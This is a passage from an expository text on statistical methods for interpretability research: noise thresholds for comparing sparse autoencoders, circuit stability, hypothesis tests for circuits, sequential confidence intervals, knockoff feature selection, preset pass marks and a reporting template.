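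To measure how much results vary across settings, Barez and colleagues suggest dividing their range by their mean. Results of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.2/0.7, or 0.29. To measure stability across paraphrases of an input, they compute 1 - Var(s)/mean(s²), where s is the effect of an intervention under each paraphrase. The score is 1 if all the effects are equal, but it can stay high when they differ widely. Effects of 0.1 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.01 and a mean square of 0.05, so they score 0.8 despite a threefold difference. The smallest and largest effects are therefore worth reporting too.

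### The smallest difference that two runs can show

Suppose a researcher runs a metric once on each of two SAEs and wants to know whether the gap between the scores is real. If each score has standard deviation σ, their difference has variance σ² + σ² = 2σ² and standard deviation σ√2. If σ were known, 95% of the differences between equally good SAEs would lie within 1.96·σ√2 of zero.

In practice the researcher estimates σ by the standard deviation s of a few reruns. The estimate is itself uncertain, so a larger multiplier t, from Student's t-distribution, replaces 1.96. The smallest reliable difference is

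t·s·√2.

With five reruns, there are 4 degrees of freedom and t is 2.776, so the gap must be at least 3.93·s. A metric with s = 0.021 therefore needs a gap of 0.083, rounded up. Chanin derives the formula this way and applies it to the benchmark noise described earlier. The threshold on sae-probes is 0.008, so two SAEs that differ by 0.005 are not distinguishable. SCR at N = 500 needs a gap of more than 0.09.

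Averaging n runs for each SAE divides the threshold by √n. The thresholds below still use s from the five original reruns.

| Runs per SAE | Smallest reliable gap | With s = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93·s | 0.083 |
| 4 | 1.96·s | 0.041 |
| 16 | 0.98·s | 0.021 |

If the researcher runs the metric five times on each SAE, the ten scores together give a better estimate of the noise. With 8 degrees of freedom, t falls to 2.306 and the threshold is 1.46·s, or 0.031.

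The formula assumes that the noise is roughly normal, independent between runs and equally large for both SAEs. Chanin calculated the published thresholds from reruns on one SAE and warns that they apply most directly to comparisons involving that SAE. The thresholds also limit only false alarms. If the true gap equals the threshold, the measured gap will fall short of it about half the time, so a measured gap below the threshold doesn't show that two SAEs are equally good.

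### How much discovered circuits vary

Several of these sources can affect circuit discovery at once. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured their effects on edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one further trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were the names task, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", which is completing a phrase such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

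When the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small was computed one input at a time, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. For EAP's gradient-based estimates, it often exceeded the mean. A connection's importance therefore varies from input to input, and the gradient estimate adds further noise.

They then repeated the whole discovery procedure on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by sampling inputs from the original set with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. They compared the circuits by the intersection over union of their connections (the Jaccard index) and recorded how often a circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

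| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average share of different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample of the inputs | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New inputs from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An index of 0.561 means that two circuits with 20 connections each share about 14. The last row is not fully comparable with the first, because the study did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Circuits for that task in the instruction-trained Llama differed from the full model on about three quarters of the inputs, so leaving the task out probably makes the paraphrasing results look better.

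Changing the settings could have a larger effect. On the greater-than task, two configurations for the instruction-trained Llama found circuits with 28 and 10 connections, and an index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. The two circuits gave a different answer from the full model on almost the same share of inputs (19% and 20%), so this error gives no reason to prefer either. Some of the disagreement comes from the difference in size, which limited the index to at most 10/28, or 0.36. The lowest index, 0.071 on the names task, is weaker evidence that good circuits vary with the settings, because both circuits differed from the full model on at least 69% of inputs and so neither explained the behaviour well.

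Low overlap can mean that several circuits are valid, that the sample is too small, or that the circuit has a stable core and other connections that vary between samples. The Jaccard index can't distinguish these cases because it counts every connection equally. Listing how often each connection appears across the bootstrap samples would reveal any stable core. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, though the average they found was well below 0.8.

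### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A stable circuit can still be wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) describes how an ideal circuit would behave and tests whether a given circuit departs from that behavior.

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should outperform each other equally often. The test counts the inputs on which the circuit scores higher and rejects equivalence if their share is too far from one half.
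- **Independence:** After the circuit's removal, the scores of the remaining network should be unrelated to those of the full model. The test measures the dependence between the two lists of scores, then shuffles one list repeatedly to see how much dependence arises by chance.
- **Minimality:** Every connection should matter. The test adds random paths to the circuit and measures how much the score changes when one of the added connections is removed again. A connection of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing these.

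Of the six published circuits tested, the two compiled with Tracr passed all three tests. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed independence and minimality, and a circuit for Python documentation passed minimality. The circuits for the names task and greater-than passed none. The discovered circuits were still far from random subnetworks, so a circuit that fails these tests can still have value.

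A pass needs careful interpretation because the tests' null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. With few inputs, there is rarely enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so almost any circuit passes. Correcting for many comparisons also makes passing easier. For 100 connections, the Bonferroni correction divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by 100, so a connection counts as unnecessary only if its p-value is below 0.0005. This makes rejecting useful connections less likely, but more useless ones remain. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that is slightly better than the model on half of the inputs and far worse on the rest would pass.

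The sufficiency test instead starts by assuming that the circuit falls short, for example that it is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits. If that were true, the circuit would beat all of 29 random circuits with a probability below 0.9^29, or about 0.047. So if it does beat all 29, the researcher can reject the assumption at the 5% level. How hard the test is to pass depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits, so Shi and colleagues recommend trying several ways.

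### Intervals that stay valid while results come in

Any intervention test uses a sample of the inputs and interventions that its claim covers. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes the target explicit. The researcher states a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions. For activation patching, the score is

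(patched output - corrupted output) / (clean output - corrupted output),

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval around the measured average with a half-width of

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

The interval contains the true average with probability at least 1 - δ. For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, it is the measured average plus or minus 0.030. The guarantee fails if the researcher checks the results as they come in and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true average.

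One remedy is to divide δ among all the possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ, so the probability is at least 1 - δ that every interval in the sequence contains the true average. This makes the intervals wider, with a margin of plus or minus 0.070 at 2,000 tests.

Asiaee gets much narrower intervals from a betting argument. To test whether the true average could be m, the researcher tracks an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit of capital and bets that the scores will differ from m. Each score Y multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(Y - m), where λ is the stake the gambler chose before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the researcher can therefore exclude m once the capital reaches 20. For example, if every score is 0.97 and the stake is always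 0.5, the capital for m = 0.9 grows by a factor of 1.035 each time and passes 20 after 88 tests. The method needs few tests when scores vary little, because the gambler then wins steadily.

On GPT-2 small's names task, Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 heads with these betting intervals.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery | Tests to establish at least 0.90 | Tests to establish at least 0.95 |
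|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the wider Hoeffding intervals, the 13-head circuit needed 1,875 tests to establish 0.90, and no circuit reached 0.95 within 2,000. Even a precise interval around a high recovery doesn't establish that a circuit is complete, since three heads recover almost as much as 13. Capping scores at 1 also hides recovery above 100%, which can mean that a circuit leaves out an opposing component. To compare two circuits, Asiaee recommends testing both on the same inputs and interventions and forming an interval for the difference, since the variation they share then cancels.

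The result holds only for the stated interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a digit classifier, keeping those whose activations varied most, and swapped activations between images. The reduced network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 68.9% of the time when that chance was 50%.

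Researchers may want to run more tests on interventions that seem to cause failures. A plain average would then be biased, but a weighted average still estimates the original quantity. If one kind of intervention makes up 10% of the stated distribution and 50% of the tests, each of its results gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. As Asiaee points out, none of this shows that the chosen score captures the mechanism. The intervals account only for sampling error.

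### Testing thousands of features

Testing 20,000 irrelevant features at the 5% level will select about 1,000 of them. The Bonferroni correction limits the probability of even one false selection, but it can require a lot of computation. When the p-values come from a comparison with randomised networks, testing 144 heads at the corrected level of 0.05/144 takes at least 2,879 such networks, because the smallest possible p-value with B networks is 1/(B + 1).

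For screening, it is often enough to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false selections among all selections. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of features:

1. Generate a copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no additional information about the label.
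2. Train one classifier on the originals and the copies together.
3. For each feature j, compute W_j, the size of the original's coefficient minus the size of the copy's.
4. Choose the smallest threshold τ at which (1 + the number of features with W_j ≤ -τ) / (the number with W_j ≥ τ) is no more than the target rate, and select the features with W_j ≥ τ.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond the other features, the original and its copy are equally likely to win. The number of clear wins by copies therefore estimates how many of the originals' wins are due to chance.

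Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labeled positive or negative. Estimating the correlations among features requires more sentences than features, so the study kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 0.1, it selected 129 of them. With 129 selected, at most 11 copies can win by the threshold or more, since (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093.

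The 10% target is an average over repetitions of the procedure, so more than 10% of these particular 129 features could be false. The copies are random and the study used a single seed, so a rerun with another seed might select a somewhat different set. The guarantee also requires copies with the right distribution. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model, but SAE activations are often exactly zero, so the guarantee is approximate at best.

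The method limits false selections but not omissions, so it doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. It can miss both of two features that carry nearly the same information, because neither adds much to the other. The selected features are associated with sentiment, but only an intervention can show whether the model uses them.

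### Fixing pass marks in advance

Fixing a pass mark before seeing the results prevents a researcher from choosing a threshold that the results meet or weakening the claim to fit them. McCann set four such pass marks for the explanation of a bracket-tracking network. One required the average KL divergence between the explanation's predictions and the network's to be below 0.0001. The measured divergence was 1.74 times that limit, so McCann reported a failure. Without the pass mark, a divergence this small could easily have counted as a success.

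A fixed threshold is not enough if the rest of the test can change. Another pass mark was a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of removing components. When attribution patching failed this test, McCann switched to integrated gradients, which match mean ablation by definition. The threshold stayed the same, but the new method was almost certain to pass. Researchers should fix the prediction method, the measurement and the inputs along with the threshold, and report any later change.

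Critics usually object that any threshold is arbitrary. Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and will need calibration, and Méloux and colleagues call their own threshold of 0.8 a suggestion for discussion. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, add that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements, not to be the final test of a study's quality.

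The objection is fair against a round number with no reason behind it. It has less force against a pass mark derived from the decision that the metric will serve. Suppose that a researcher uses a metric to decide which features to test by intervention. Each test costs 1 unit, and missing an important feature costs 20. A test is then worthwhile if the probability that the feature matters is above 1/20, or 5%. An engineer wants to use the same metric to delete features permanently. Deleting an unimportant feature saves 1 unit and deleting an important one costs 99, so deletion pays only if

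(1 - p)·1 > p·99,

which means that the probability p has to be below 1%.

To estimate p, they can randomly sample low-scoring features and measure their effects. If none of 100 sampled features matters, the true share could still be about 3%, because a 3% share would produce that result with probability 0.97^100, or 0.048. With that result, the metric passes for the researcher, who would skip the low-scoring features, but not for the engineer, who would delete them. The engineer would need a sample of 299 with no important features.

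Researchers should compare the whole interval, not just the estimate, with the pass mark. If high values are good, the metric passes when the whole interval is above the mark and fails when it is all below. If the interval includes the mark, the result is undecided and more data are needed.

### From results to permitted uses

Averaging the test results into one grade would hide which uses they support. The following table instead matches common patterns of results with uses.

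| Pattern of results | Permitted use | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the invariance, sensitivity, recovery and intervention tests | Estimating effects for the tested kinds of input and intervention | That the explanation is the only one, or that it covers other interventions |
| Invariant and good at recovery, but poor at predicting interventions | Screening, to choose which components to test by intervention | Causal claims based on the score alone |
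| Predicts interventions, but recovers known mechanisms poorly | Predicting or controlling the output | That the high-scoring components make up the mechanism |
| Ranks effects correctly, but gets their sizes wrong | Deciding which component to examine first | That an effect is large, small or absent |
| Predicts interventions, but changes when the weights are rescaled | Networks in one stated standard form | Comparisons between networks with different scaling |
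| Same score on trained and random networks | Describing the inputs or the architecture | That training produced the property |
| Misses a positive control | None under the conditions where it missed | That the property is absent |
| Stable on one network, but not across training seeds | Claims about that network | Claims about the architecture or training method |
| Interval includes the pass mark | None until there are more data | Either a pass or a failure |

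Untested properties count as undecided. For example, a metric that has passed tests only on synthetic networks is suitable only for screening in a language model until somebody compares its predictions with the results of interventions on that model.

### A reporting template

Readers can judge a verdict only if they know how the researchers reached it. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the MIAME standard, which lists the minimum information that a report on a microarray experiment must contain.

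A similar list for interpretability metrics can be short. The example applies it to G, the activation times the gradient, in the three-unit network. Researchers should fill in the claim, the procedure and the pass mark before running the tests.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Component, property, inputs and intended decision | G_i equals the drop in y when unit i becomes zero, for inputs with h1 + h2 below 1; used to choose units for removal |
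| Procedure | Formula, code version and settings | Activation times gradient, with no adjustable settings |
| Pass mark | Threshold and the reason for it | Exact agreement, because the output is linear on these inputs |
| Invariance | Rewrites tried, change in output, change in scores | Scaling unit 1 by 10 changes neither the output nor the scores |
| Controls | Scores with the property present and absent | Connected units score above 0 when active, and the disconnected unit scores 0 |
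| Recovery | Agreement with a known mechanism, and the chance level | AUROC of 1 at (0.3, 0.4, 1), where chance is 0.5 |
| Interventions | Inputs and replacement values, predicted and actual changes | At (0.25, 0.5, 2), zeroing each unit in turn lowers y by (0.25, 0.5, 0), as predicted |
| Noise | What varied, number of repeats, intervals, number of comparisons | No randomness in the metric or the network |
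| Failures | Every failed test and every change of plan | At (1.5, 0.2, 1), outside the claim, G is 0 for unit 1 but removing it lowers y by 0.8 |
| Permitted use | The decision that the results support, and its limits | Choosing single units to remove when h1 + h2 is below 1 |
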